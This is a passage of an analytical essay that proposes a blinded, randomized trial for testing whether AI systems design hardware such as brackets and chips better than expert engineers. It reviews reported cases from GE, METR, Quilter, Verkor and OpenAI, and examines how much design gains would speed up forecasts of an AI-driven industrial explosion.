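Supporters of AI design can reasonably reply that all of these are faults in the scores. If people want cheap brackets or robots with fewer pieces, they can add those things to the objective. For the bracket, the system could minimise:

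unit cost + (value of removing a kilogram × weight in kilograms)

With the car's figure of about $9 per kilogram, the cast bracket is clearly better by this formula at 100,000 copies. With the aircraft's figure of about $1,130 per kilogram, the two brackets come out equal.

There is good evidence that this works for costs that software can calculate. When Nehme and colleagues asked their agents for lighter robots, the agents made them much lighter in simulation, mostly by removing structure that the obstacle didn't require. The agents could probably have reduced the number of pieces too if a task had rewarded it. The second Airbus partition is an even better example, because the software had to design it for casting and the companies say it was still as light as the first.

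Adding a cost to the score is less effective if a design can make up for a poor result on it with higher marks elsewhere. An automated reviewer in Yu and colleagues' system scored each foundation out of 100, with 30% of the score for steel, 25% for cost and 15% each for capacity, fatigue life and ease of construction. A design needed at least 85 overall and at least 60 in each category. One that scored only 60 for ease of construction could still get 94 overall, so the scoring did little to steer the system toward foundations that shipyards would find easy to build. A higher minimum for that category would fix this only if the category accurately measured ease of construction.

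Manufacturing cost is difficult to judge because most estimates of it are themselves proxy metrics. Nehme and colleagues devised a score for ease of assembly, but they chose its weights and haven't validated them, and its time estimates were too low. A system that minimised the number of pieces might combine many simple ones into a single complicated piece that is slow to print and impossible to repair. The optimiser's curse also applies to costs. Among thousands of candidates, the one with the lowest estimated cost will probably cost more than the software estimated.

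Other requirements have no quick test. Simulating a lattice in a crash was so difficult that GM and Autodesk couldn't simply include it in every step of the search. The classification society's questions came from people who had read the whole design, and no formula could have produced all of them in advance.

The hardest requirements to add are the ones nobody has thought of. Experienced engineers often follow rules they have never written down, such as leaving room for a spanner. If a company's score includes only the written requirements, its AI system has fewer requirements to meet than its engineers normally do. Human designers miss requirements too, and one of the NASA engineers' four designs was impractical to mill or print.

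An inexpensive check is to ask the same manufacturers to quote for both designs at the same volume. A manufacturer that overlooks a cost will lose money on the order, so it has a strong incentive to notice awkward tolerances, slow finishing and high scrap rates. Quotes wouldn't cover repairs or certification, but they would test a claim of lower cost much better than multiplying the weight of the steel by a fixed price.

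## A test that could establish superiority over experts

Price quotes from manufacturers can test a claim about cost, but a claim of superhuman design covers more than cost. Each case so far has only part of the evidence such a claim would need. Kim and colleagues measured real jumps but compared them with a weak baseline. ArchAgent v2 was compared with strong human designs, but only in a simulator. RoboBuilder built its robots but did not compare them with the work of human designers. One well-designed trial could supply all of this evidence.

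### Choosing tasks and fixing the rules

The organisers first name a field, such as metal brackets weighing under 2 kg. They collect several hundred real specifications from companies and draw 20 at random. A random draw stops the AI's developer from picking tasks that suit its system, and it makes the result evidence about the specifications that weren't drawn. The specifications should be unpublished, because a language model may have seen published designs during training.

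Next, before anyone starts designing, the organisers fix every requirement for each bracket, its production volume and the value of saving a kilogram, so that one formula for cost and weight can score all the entries. They also decide how large a difference counts as a win and how to treat an entry that breaks a rule. The simplest choice is to count such an entry as a loss.

*System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of an online Harvard textbook, recommends similar precautions for comparing AI-assisted and conventional chip design. Under its protocol, evaluators freeze the exact version of the AI system, keep data on every assigned task and judge the claim supported, unsupported or unresolved. Many trials would probably end unresolved, and organisers should be willing to say so.

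### Teams, budgets and final entries

Suppose the organisers recruit ten teams of engineers who design brackets for a living, and offer prizes to give them a reason to try hard. They assign five teams at random to work without the AI system and five to work with it. The AI system also competes alone.

Every competitor can spend up to $10,000 on each bracket, including salaries, computation, software licences and test prints. If someone writes prompts for the AI system or picks among its candidates, that person's time counts towards the AI system's budget. All competitors can use the same simulators, optimisers and a program that checks whether a design obeys the rules.

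Competitors can simulate as many candidates as their budgets allow, but each submits one final entry per task. Without that limit, an AI system could submit a hundred brackets and be scored on whichever one tested best.

### Building and measuring every entry

With 11 competitors and 20 tasks, there are 220 entries. An outside manufacturer builds all of them, since building only the promising ones would hide failures. It receives files marked with random numbers, so it doesn't know who or what designed each bracket. A laboratory with no stake in the result then tests the brackets in random order.

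Technicians might still guess that an oddly shaped bracket came from software, so the test procedure should not depend on their judgement. For example, a machine could record the load at which each bracket bends permanently. Afterwards the organisers publish every design, score, budget and failure.

Building this many objects is practical if they are small. Nehme and colleagues built and tested 135 robots, and at their rate 220 similar ones would take about 390 hours. The engineers would cost far more than the building and testing. If ten teams each spent their full budget on 20 brackets, they would cost $2 million.

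### Experts working with AI

The five teams that have the AI system test whether engineers still improve on what the AI does alone, which a contest between AI and unaided experts can't test. If these teams beat the AI alone, engineers still add something, even if the AI beats every unaided team. If they only match it, a company could probably design many more brackets without hiring more engineers. The teams could also do worse than the AI alone, by overruling good designs.

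Random assignment matters because engineers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. MIT's 2026 JARVIS Challenge shows the problem. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, 31 undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with essentially unlimited use of AI. Two teams reached full engine tests. The winning team, which had resisted using AI, built an engine that produced net thrust, while the rotor seized in the engine built by the other team, which had used AI heavily.

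This isn't good evidence that AI made the engines worse. The winners knew more about turbines at the start, and one of the professors said performance correlated strongly with year in school. The second team also lost weeks to supplier problems. The competition didn't include a team barred from using AI or an AI system working without students.

It is hard to find a contest in which AI systems compete against teams of professional hardware engineers and the entries are then built. JARVIS comes close because it required a working machine, but its competitors were students who all had the same AI tools.

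### What 15 wins out of 20 would show

Suppose the AI system beats the median unaided team, meaning the third-best of the five entries, on 15 of the 20 tasks. A sign test asks how often a result at least this good would happen if the two sides were equally good. Each task would then be like a coin toss, so the probability is:

p = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

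C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose which 15 tasks the AI wins. The test is one-sided because it counts only results that favour the AI. A p-value of 0.02 is reasonably strong evidence that the AI wins more than half the time, but it isn't the probability that the two sides are equally good. With 14 wins, p would be 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The sign test ignores the size of each win. If the AI's brackets were 1% lighter on 15 tasks and 20% heavier on the other five, p would still be 0.02, even though they would be 4.25% heavier on average. The organisers should therefore report the margin on every task as well as the number of wins.

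Even the frequency of wins is uncertain, because 15 wins out of 20 is compatible with a true win rate from about 51% to 91%. A trial this small can also easily miss a real advantage. If the AI had a true win rate of 60%, it would have only a 13% chance of reaching 15 wins. The organisers would need more than 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 20 tasks consist of five groups of four nearly identical brackets, and the AI wins every task in four of the groups. Counting 16 wins out of 20 gives p = 0.006, but counting four groups out of five gives p = 0.19. Repeated runs on one task aren't independent either. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* points out that repeating ten tasks more times still leaves only ten independent tasks.

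The test has three kinds of competitor, so it involves three comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one could be as high as 15%. Naming the main comparison in advance avoids this increase.

### Beating the median team and beating the best

Beating the median team is much easier than beating the best one. An AI system exactly as good as each of the five unaided teams would beat the median entry half the time but the best entry only one time in six, or about three times in 20 tasks.

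If the AI beat the best of the five entries on seven of the 20 tasks, that would be good evidence that it was better than a typical team (p = 0.04). But it would have lost to at least one team on each of the other 13, so nobody should call it superhuman.

Comparing the AI with the best entry on each task is a harsh test, because the five teams together get five attempts and five budgets. It is fairer to pick the strongest team in a qualifying round and compare the AI with that team on all 20 tasks. The organisers shouldn't use the main trial's results to pick the team, because luck could decide which team comes top.

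The best of five teams may also be well below the best in the world. An open contest helps because brilliant designers the organisers have never heard of can enter.

### The 2013 General Electric bracket challenge

General Electric (GE) ran such a contest in 2013 for a titanium bracket that supports a jet engine's cover during servicing. *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge*, by Carter, Erno and colleagues, reports that almost 700 people submitted designs. Entries came from 56 countries, and the winner received $7,000 (GE, 2013).

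The rules fixed the alloy, the minimum wall thickness, the space the bracket could fill and four loads it had to bear. GE's engineers ranked the entries by volume and simulated them, starting with the lightest, until ten had passed. They then printed those ten and applied loads to them on test machines.

The winning bracket weighed 327 g, 84% less than the original's 2,033 g, according to GrabCAD, the company that hosted the contest. The original was a weak baseline for weight, because an AI-designed bracket half as heavy would still have been about three times the weight of the human winner's.

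Building the finalists was also useful. GrabCAD reports that all ten passed in simulation, but one failed under a straight pull in the physical test. Carter and colleagues add that some of the others bent permanently, while the top three showed no measurable bending.

The contest had open entry, fixed rules and physical tests, but no AI entrant. It covered only one part, and contestants could spend as much time as they liked. GE did the measuring itself, although it had no entry to favour.

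Anyone planning a larger trial can learn from its problems. The judges disqualified several promising entries for extending outside the permitted space, though some would probably have fitted the real engine. Some entrants apparently hadn't simulated their designs. The judges were "simply overwhelmed" by the work and wished that a program had checked the basic rules while entrants could still correct their designs.

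### RE-Bench and the effect of time budgets

The evaluation organisation METR gave experts and AI systems equal time on seven tasks in a different field, machine-learning research. The tasks in its RE-Bench, published in 2024, included making a program run faster on a graphics processor, and 61 experts took part.

With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. When both sides had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

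Those agents are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current AI, but the finding that the winner depended on the budget is still useful. A hardware trial with a single budget of $10,000 could give the opposite result to one with $100,000, particularly if engineers make better use of extra time than the AI does. Organisers could check this by running a few of the tasks at both budgets.

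RE-Bench's tasks were also much cheaper to score than hardware designs would be, because a computer could run each solution and measure the result without anyone having to build anything.

### Thirty experts and GPT-4o

In *Predictive Prototyping*, Yong and Camburn (2026) compared AI and expert predictions about objects that people had already built. Thirty industry experts, with an average of 5.2 years of experience, saw sketches and descriptions of 12 designs, including an emergency light, a ventilator and a go-kart. They predicted each design's cost and performance. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the same questions 30 times, both with and without access to a database of do-it-yourself projects.

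| | Typical error on cost | Typical error on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 194% | 385% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 109% |
| GPT-4o with the database | 20% | 33% |

GPT-4o was far more accurate, but the experts did somewhat better at identifying strengths and weaknesses in how the designs would work for users.

The study had many experts and gave both sides the same information. However, a few large mistakes may account for much of the experts' average error. For instance, some mistook a $43 model rocket for a real space rocket. The correct answers came from project descriptions, some of them from online collections, and not from new measurements. If any of the 12 designs were in the database or in GPT-4o's training data, the model may have partly looked up the answers.

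Predicting the cost of a go-kart is also a different skill from designing a good one. In a separate case study, Yong and Camburn did test a new design, adding internal vanes suggested by GPT-4o to a commercial hair-dryer nozzle. The vanes increased airflow by 10% on average. The new nozzle also beat one from generative design software, although that software was minimising weight and pressure loss, not maximising airflow.

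This case study resembles the arm in which experts work with AI, but it has no arm in which experts work without it. An engineer trying to improve the airflow without AI might also have thought of vanes.

### When a full trial is too slow

AI developers could object that a trial like this would be out of date before it ended. Twenty brackets at a week each would take the teams 20 weeks, and manufacturing and testing would take longer. Research already lags behind the models. Yong and Camburn's 2026 paper, for example, tested a model from 2024. Better AI wouldn't speed up manufacturing, which Zoltan Spakovszky, one of the professors who ran JARVIS, said remained the limiting step, not design or analysis.

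The objection holds for the first trial but is weaker for later ones. The human designs are the expensive part, and they don't become obsolete when a developer releases a new model. If the organisers keep the tasks and human entries secret, they can test a new AI system by building just 20 more brackets. They would need new human entries only when engineers' tools had improved substantially. If an AI system wins, its successors will probably win too, but a loss may be weak evidence about a model released six months later.

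If the entries were chips, manufacturing all 220 would be too expensive. The organisers could test most of them on FPGAs and manufacture only a random sample, chosen after all the designs were final. Developers who can't afford even that have cheaper options.

#### Sealed predictions

A developer can give an outsider its predictions of how its designs will perform before anyone builds them. The outsider then picks a few designs at random, has them built and publishes the errors. Small errors would make the developer's other simulated results more believable. Architect Labs could do this for the planned TSMC version of its Redwood chip.

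GE's designers similarly used the company's optimisation software to predict the outcome of the bracket contest before it opened. GPT-4o's predictions for the nozzle, which Yong and Camburn published beside the measurements, show why recording predictions is useful. The measured airflow gain of 10% was within the predicted range of 10–15%, but noise improved by 3%, less than the predicted 6–12%.

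Accurate predictions don't show that a design is better than an expert's. To test that, engineers could make sealed predictions too. For example, before OpenAI's model worked on a block of an AMD chip, AMD's engineers could have written down how much they expected to improve that block by themselves. Their estimate would be an imperfect baseline, but nobody could adjust it after seeing the model's result.

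#### Audits of company records

Companies that use AI in design have records of which projects they tried, how long engineers worked on each and which changes they kept. An outside auditor could read these records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals and averages. For the AMD chips, OpenAI has published a gain of "up to 14%". The auditor could report the average gain across all the blocks that OpenAI's model worked on.

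But an audit can only count what employees recorded, and engineers may have given the model the blocks where they expected it to do well. A company could avoid that selection bias by choosing at random which blocks get AI help. This would add little expense, because the company has to design all the blocks anyway. The remaining blocks, designed by experienced engineers for real products, would serve as the comparison group.

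### A scale of evidence

The scale below combines the kind of test with the quality of the baseline and the number of tasks.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simulated win over a weak or unnamed baseline | The design is worth testing further | Frostbite |
| 2 | A simulated win over strong expert entries on held-out tests | The design is better, if the simulator is right | ArchAgent v2's prefetcher |
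| 3 | A built and measured win over one baseline | A real improvement on that baseline | The jumping robot |
| 4 | A built win over several expert teams, measured by outsiders | Superiority on that task | GE's contest, if an AI system had entered and outsiders had measured |
| 5 | Wins over the best teams on many randomly drawn tasks, at matched budgets | Superhuman design in that field | The trial described above |
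| 6 | Level 5, followed by repeated success in production | An advantage that survives manufacturing, repair and years of use | AlphaChip, for production use only |

Some well-known results don't reach the first level because they include no rival design. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) discusses OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra can turn a schematic into a complete circuit board layout. Posch asks whether this is more than a party trick that, like most automatic routing tools, works under controlled conditions. Even if it always worked, that would show that the model can do the job, but not that it does it better than experts.

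A working prototype can have the same limitation. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* describes a computer with circuit boards laid out by Quilter's software, which reportedly started at the first attempt. An engineer first drew up the schematic, chose the components and set the constraints. Quilter says that cleaning up the software's layout then took 38.5 hours, and compares this with a quoted 428 hours for a similar build without AI. That comparison only concerns speed. No second team designed the same computer, so we can't tell whether Quilter's layout is better than an expert's.

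The levels are only a rough order. ArchAgent v2's simulated win over a contest winner is arguably better evidence of design skill than the jumping robot's measured win over its makers' first version, even though the robot's result is a level higher.

Evidence from production use also needs a comparison. To reach level 6, Google would have to keep assigning some of its TPU blocks to engineers who work without AlphaChip.

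## What forecasts of an industrial takeoff need to know

How fast industry could grow depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. Better designs can speed this up, but so can cheaper labour, quicker construction or more electricity. A trial establishing that an AI system designs better brackets than the best engineers would therefore tell forecasters little about how fast industry could grow.

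### The industrial explosion argument

Today, a company that builds a second factory has to find people to work in it, so the supply of workers limits how fast production can grow. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider what would happen if AI-controlled robots could do all physical work. Robots could then build and run factories that make more robots. Each round would leave more robots to work on the next, so production would grow exponentially. If robots also became cheaper to make, each doubling would take less time than the last.

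Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers. Eventually, very small machines do the building, and their number might double in days or weeks. This last estimate comes from animal populations, which can double in days for fruit flies and in about six weeks for rats.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year for the first robot factories. One of their two methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $0.48 of value for each dollar of physical capital, so if all of that value went into new capital, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster.

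The other way is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But growth at that pace would require building new factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost. They call the essay a rough research note, and both estimates are very uncertain.

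Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

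Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder's earlier *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argues that they are in effect predicting that AI won't automate everything. That may be right, but it is a prediction about technology.

### Which assumptions depend on design ability

Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so the basic argument doesn't depend on superhuman design. An economy that kept copying 2017 factories would double every year if robots could do the work. Somebody still has to design those robots, but Binder thinks the hardware is nearly good enough already. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms for decades, so he thinks the missing part is a machine that can control the arms. If he is wrong and robots need much better hands or motors, design ability would matter from the start.

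Doubling faster than once a year depends more on design. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if companies redesigned production for a world without human workers. Vehicles wouldn't need driver's cabs, companies wouldn't need offices, and cheap machines that wear out quickly would replace machines built to last 30 years. A competent engineer could probably do any one of these redesigns, but there would be an enormous number of them. This estimate therefore depends more on a large supply of cheap, competent design work than on designs that beat the best experts.

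Growth can keep accelerating only if hardware keeps getting cheaper. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries as production grew, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. This implies that each doubling cuts the cost of a robot by 13% to 50%. For the economy as a whole, their figure is a halving of costs every three doublings, or about 21% per doubling.

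But physical output now takes decades to double, so engineers have had decades to find each 21% saving. If output doubled every year, AI systems would have to find similar savings perhaps 20 or 30 times as fast. Some savings come from producing in larger quantities, which requires less new design. The rest would depend on how quickly AI can improve a design and find out whether the improvement works.

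Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for weekly doubling. Doubling that fast would require machines unlike anything people have built, and results for brackets and processors are almost no evidence about whether AI could design such machines.

### A simple model of growth

The effect of better designs is easier to see in a model with three quantities:

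growth rate = (yearly output per robot / cost of a robot) − depreciation

"Robot" here means the machine plus its share of the factories, power plants and mines needed to make and run it. The model assumes all output goes into making more robots. Depreciation is the share of robots that wear out each year. The doubling time is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate.

As an invented example, suppose that each year a robot produces output worth 80% of its own cost and 10% of robots wear out. The growth rate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the number of robots doubles every 0.99 years. If a better design makes robots 10% cheaper, the growth rate rises to 0.8/0.9 − 0.1 = 0.79. The table compares a single 10% cost cut with a 10% cut at the start of every year.

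| Cost of a robot | Doubling time in the fifth year | Growth in robots over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.99 years | 33-fold |
| Falls by 10% once, at the start | 0.88 years | 52-fold |
| Falls by 10% every year | 0.55 years | 156-fold |

Even a well-documented victory over human experts is evidence of only one cost reduction. To cut costs by 10% every year, an AI system must, by the fifth year, find another 10% in a design it has already improved four times. Forecasters need to know how large the gains are each year and how many years they continue. An AI system that never beat an expert team in a contest but kept cutting costs by 10% a year would do far more for growth than one that won by 10% and then stopped improving.

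Forecasts also have to account for how much of the economy the gains cover. If a new design makes gearboxes 30% cheaper, and gearboxes are a tenth of the cost of a robot, the robot becomes 3% cheaper. The doubling time falls only from 0.99 to 0.96 years.

Binder's calculations suggest that even a much better robot would have a limited effect on growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the economy still doubles in just over two years if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he expects. Robots would be a small part of total capital, most of which would be things like machinery, buildings and power plants. A cheaper way to build steel mills would probably speed up growth more than a much better robot arm.

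### Faster design without better design

AI could also speed up growth with designs that are no better than an expert's, by producing them sooner. Suppose that design takes 30% of the time needed to develop a product. The rest goes on testing, building prototypes and preparing the factory. If AI makes design ten times faster, the speed-up for the whole cycle is:

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/10) ≈ 1.37

Even if design took no time, the cycle would be only 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

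A speed-up of 1.37 times is still valuable if it applies to every generation of a product. Suppose engineers release a new robot each year, and each is 10% cheaper than the last. If AI makes each cycle 1.37 times faster, they can release nearly seven generations in five years instead of five. In the growth model, the doubling time would then fall to about 0.45 years instead of 0.55, even though each generation would still be only 10% cheaper than the last.

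### Three claims of fast design

The best-known claims about design speed concern a circuit board, a processor and a data-centre chip, and each covers a different part of the development cycle.

#### Quilter's computer

In December 2025, Quilter presented what it called the first computer designed by AI. Quilter's software had laid out the computer's boards. Its *Project Speedrun* reports 38.5 hours of clean-up, about one-eleventh of the labour quoted for laying out the boards by hand, but this comparison relies on a quote rather than measured hours of manual work.

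The claim became stronger as it spread. I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World’s First Computer Designed by AI* (2025) reports that one engineer went from a schematic to manufacturing-ready files in less than a week. SlashGear reports that the computer went from concept to a running machine in that time, which would have to include manufacturing the boards and fitting 843 components.

There was also little concept work to do. Quilter kept a schematic published by the chipmaker NXP so that any failure would be due to the layout, according to a Quilter blog post quoted on the discussion page *Linux computer with 843 components designed by AI boots on first attempt*.

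This was a sensible way to test layout software, and the computer ran its operating system, according to Nijhawan (2026). The project is good evidence that AI can greatly reduce the labour of board layout, but weak evidence for Quilter's advertised tenfold increase in the speed of hardware research and development. If layout took a quarter of a project's time, making it 11 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.3 times faster.

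#### Verkor's processor

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an AI agent that designed a processor core in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The agent, built by their startup Verkor, wrote the circuit code, compared its behaviour with a reference simulator, fixed the bugs and produced a layout. The core's estimated clock speed was 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz target in the specification. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance with that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. Nobody had manufactured the core when daily.dev summarised the project in *How agentic AI chip design built a full RISC-V core*.

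Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares the agent's 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months that commercial chips usually take. But that range is for advanced chips that need hundreds of engineers and cost over $400 million. Verkor's core has a simple five-stage structure, which the specification prescribed, and university students build similar cores as coursework. A fairer baseline would be the time one experienced engineer needs to design the same core, which Verkor doesn't report.

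Very short design times aren't new either. RISC-V (2023), the organisation behind the instruction set that Verkor used, publicised a claim that Chinese researchers had used AI to design a processor in under five hours. That processor performed about as well as an Intel 486, a chip from 1989. By 2026, the reported design time had gone up, but the resulting processor was comparable to chips from roughly two decades after the 486. What an AI system can design in a day is therefore more informative than how quickly it can design something simple.

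By this measure, Verkor has made quick progress. Two months after the first paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described a new version of the agent that spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for language models. The agent started from a published compression algorithm, an existing software version and about a page of instructions. The accelerator has 5,129 arithmetic units, and the agent fitted it to an FPGA. Krishna and colleagues say the new version can handle tasks 80 times larger than the old one could in December 2025.

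Testing was still a bottleneck. Verkor wanted to simulate the accelerator on samples of around 32,000 tokens, but had only enough servers for 64. When the agent designed a small circuit for adding numbers, it spent most of its effort on tests. Krishna and colleagues had already warned in March that verification often accounts for over half of a chip's development cost, and that agents must handle the entire process because, under Amdahl's law, the steps they don't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose design takes 30% of the time and verification 50%. If AI made both ten times faster, the whole cycle would be about 3.6 times as fast, compared with about 1.4 times if it sped up only design.

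#### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a much stronger example because it is a working advanced chip. In June, OpenAI (2026) summarised the chip's nine-month schedule as "from design to production", although the nine months ended at tape-out.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a longer history, with design work starting in mid-2024 and tape-out in November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. This and the nine-month account can both be right if the first seven months went on recruitment and early planning. The nine months would then have started in February 2025, which fits OpenAI's statement that it began using its models on the chip in early 2025.

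Production takes much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI had engineering samples, and a revised version of the chip was still at the factory. Shan and colleagues expect output to increase gradually during 2027, with most of it coming late in the year. On that schedule, getting from the start of design to large-scale production will have taken about 42 months. If the nine months would have been 18 without AI, the whole programme would have taken 51 months, so AI would have made it only about 1.2 times as fast.

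AI may have saved less than that. OpenAI says its models accelerated "parts of" the process, but it also credits close work between its hardware and software teams and its partner Broadcom's experience. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, practical decisions and talented team.

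### How narrow gains could accumulate

None of these projects had to produce a superhuman design to be useful, and a forecaster could reasonably expect many such gains to produce rapid growth together. Gains at different stages of production multiply. Suppose one redesign lets a robot use 10% fewer parts, another cuts the machine time for each part by 10%, and a third makes an hour of machine time 10% cheaper. Together they cut the cost of making a robot's parts by 27%. If every cost in the growth model fell by that much, the doubling time would fall from 0.99 years to 0.69.

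Most products also contain many ordinary components that experts have never had time to optimise. An AI system would only have to match a good engineer to make these cheaper. Whole factories have room to improve too. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a US plant near the top of its industry produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, although this speeds up growth only modestly in his model.

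The gains also appear to be continuing. OpenAI's models went from helping with the company's first chip to improving AMD's mature designs, where OpenAI claims a year of progress in under five months. Verkor's agent took on much larger tasks within half a year. Better chips make it cheaper to run the models that design the next chips, so some of the gains could feed back into chip design.

The main weakness of this case is that much of the evidence comes from chip designs, which software can check quickly. Improvements may come much more slowly in steelmaking or construction, where a test can take months.

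### Limits from factories, parts and power

Growth also depends on the industries that improve most slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* defines an industry's payback time as how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other industries. The industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow. With current technology, that industry is energy. Better robots and chips wouldn't remove this limit unless they also made power plants cheaper or more productive.

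Scarce parts create a similar problem. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They think the nearest limit on production is the supply of reducers, precision gears that make a motor turn more slowly but with more force. Their typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year.

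If an AI system designed a humanoid with half as many planetary reducers, the limit would still be 500,000 robots, because each would need as many cycloidal reducers as before. Halving both types would raise the limit to a million, at which point a third type of reducer would run short. But Denain and Rivière think reducer makers could increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged, even with human engineers in charge.

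#### Construction delays

Delays limit growth in a different way, because a factory produces nothing while it is under construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shows the effect with a simple model. Let a be the yearly output per unit of capital, L the delay in years before new capital starts work, and g the growth rate. Ignoring depreciation:

g = a × e^(−gL)

The capital that enters use today comes from what the economy produced L years ago, when it was e^(−gL) times its present size. The table shows what happens when better designs double output per unit of capital from 0.8 to 1.6.

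| Delay | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Increase in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 years | 0.43 years | 2.0 times |
| 3 months | 1.03 years | 0.58 years | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 1.41 years | 0.92 years | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 1.84 years | 1.28 years | 1.4 times |

If factories take two years to build, even a tenfold increase in output per unit of capital would multiply the growth rate by only about 2.7. Better designs therefore matter less when construction is slow, unless they also make factories quicker to build.

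The speed of construction is uncertain. Denain and Rivière find that companies can build a factory in six to nine months in China, but usually need two years or more in the West. Binder thinks that robots working day and night could finish one in three to six months. The average delay between buying materials and finishing the factory would be about half that, because builders buy materials throughout the project. If he is right, these delays would reduce growth only moderately.

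#### Work that people still have to do

Testing and integration may also need people for longer than other work does. RoboBuilder needed about 240 hours of hand assembly even for small robots, and each failed design for a large machine could delay a project by months.

Binder has a good answer to the part of this objection that concerns a shortage of workers. If people had to do only one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But moving workers doesn't shorten the time it takes for concrete to harden or a fatigue test to finish.

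Growth would be slow for the first few years in any case, because the economy would start with very few robots and too few of the machines that make them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that total output would take about five years to double at first, if all current US investment in physical capital went into automated production. During that period, growth would depend more on how quickly companies redirected existing factories than on whether AI or people designed the robots.

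A reader's comment on Part 1 suggests that advanced chips could be the main constraint, since chip factories are complicated and slow to build. Binder replies that they would be a small fraction of total capital, but accepts that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chipmaking with a larger industry. AI has shown its clearest design gains in chips, but a better chip design doesn't make a chip factory quicker to build.

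### Observations that should change a forecast

Several observations should make forecasters expect faster growth:

- The cost of similar robots, machine tools or power plants falls by at least 10% a year for several years, with no loss of output or lifespan.
- AI keeps finding gains in the same product, and the fourth redesign saves about as much as the first.
- Large savings appear in energy and construction as well as in chips.
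- The time from specification to volume production falls across a company's whole range of products, counting the projects it abandoned.
- More of the difficult designs that pass in simulation also work when somebody builds them.

Other observations should make them expect slower growth:

- Gains shrink with each redesign, for example from 10% to 4% and then to 1%.
- Design keeps getting faster, but products don't reach customers any sooner.
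- AI does well mainly on tasks that software can check cheaply.
- New factories still take two years to build, even when money is plentiful.
- Reducers or other scarce parts become more expensive as robot makers expand.

A forecast should barely change after a simulated win over a weak baseline, or after an announcement that AI has designed a simple processor in one hour instead of 12. A win for AI-designed brackets at level 5 of the scale of evidence would deserve more weight. But brackets are a tiny part of a factory's cost, so the win would matter mainly as a sign that the same methods might work on machine tools and power plants.
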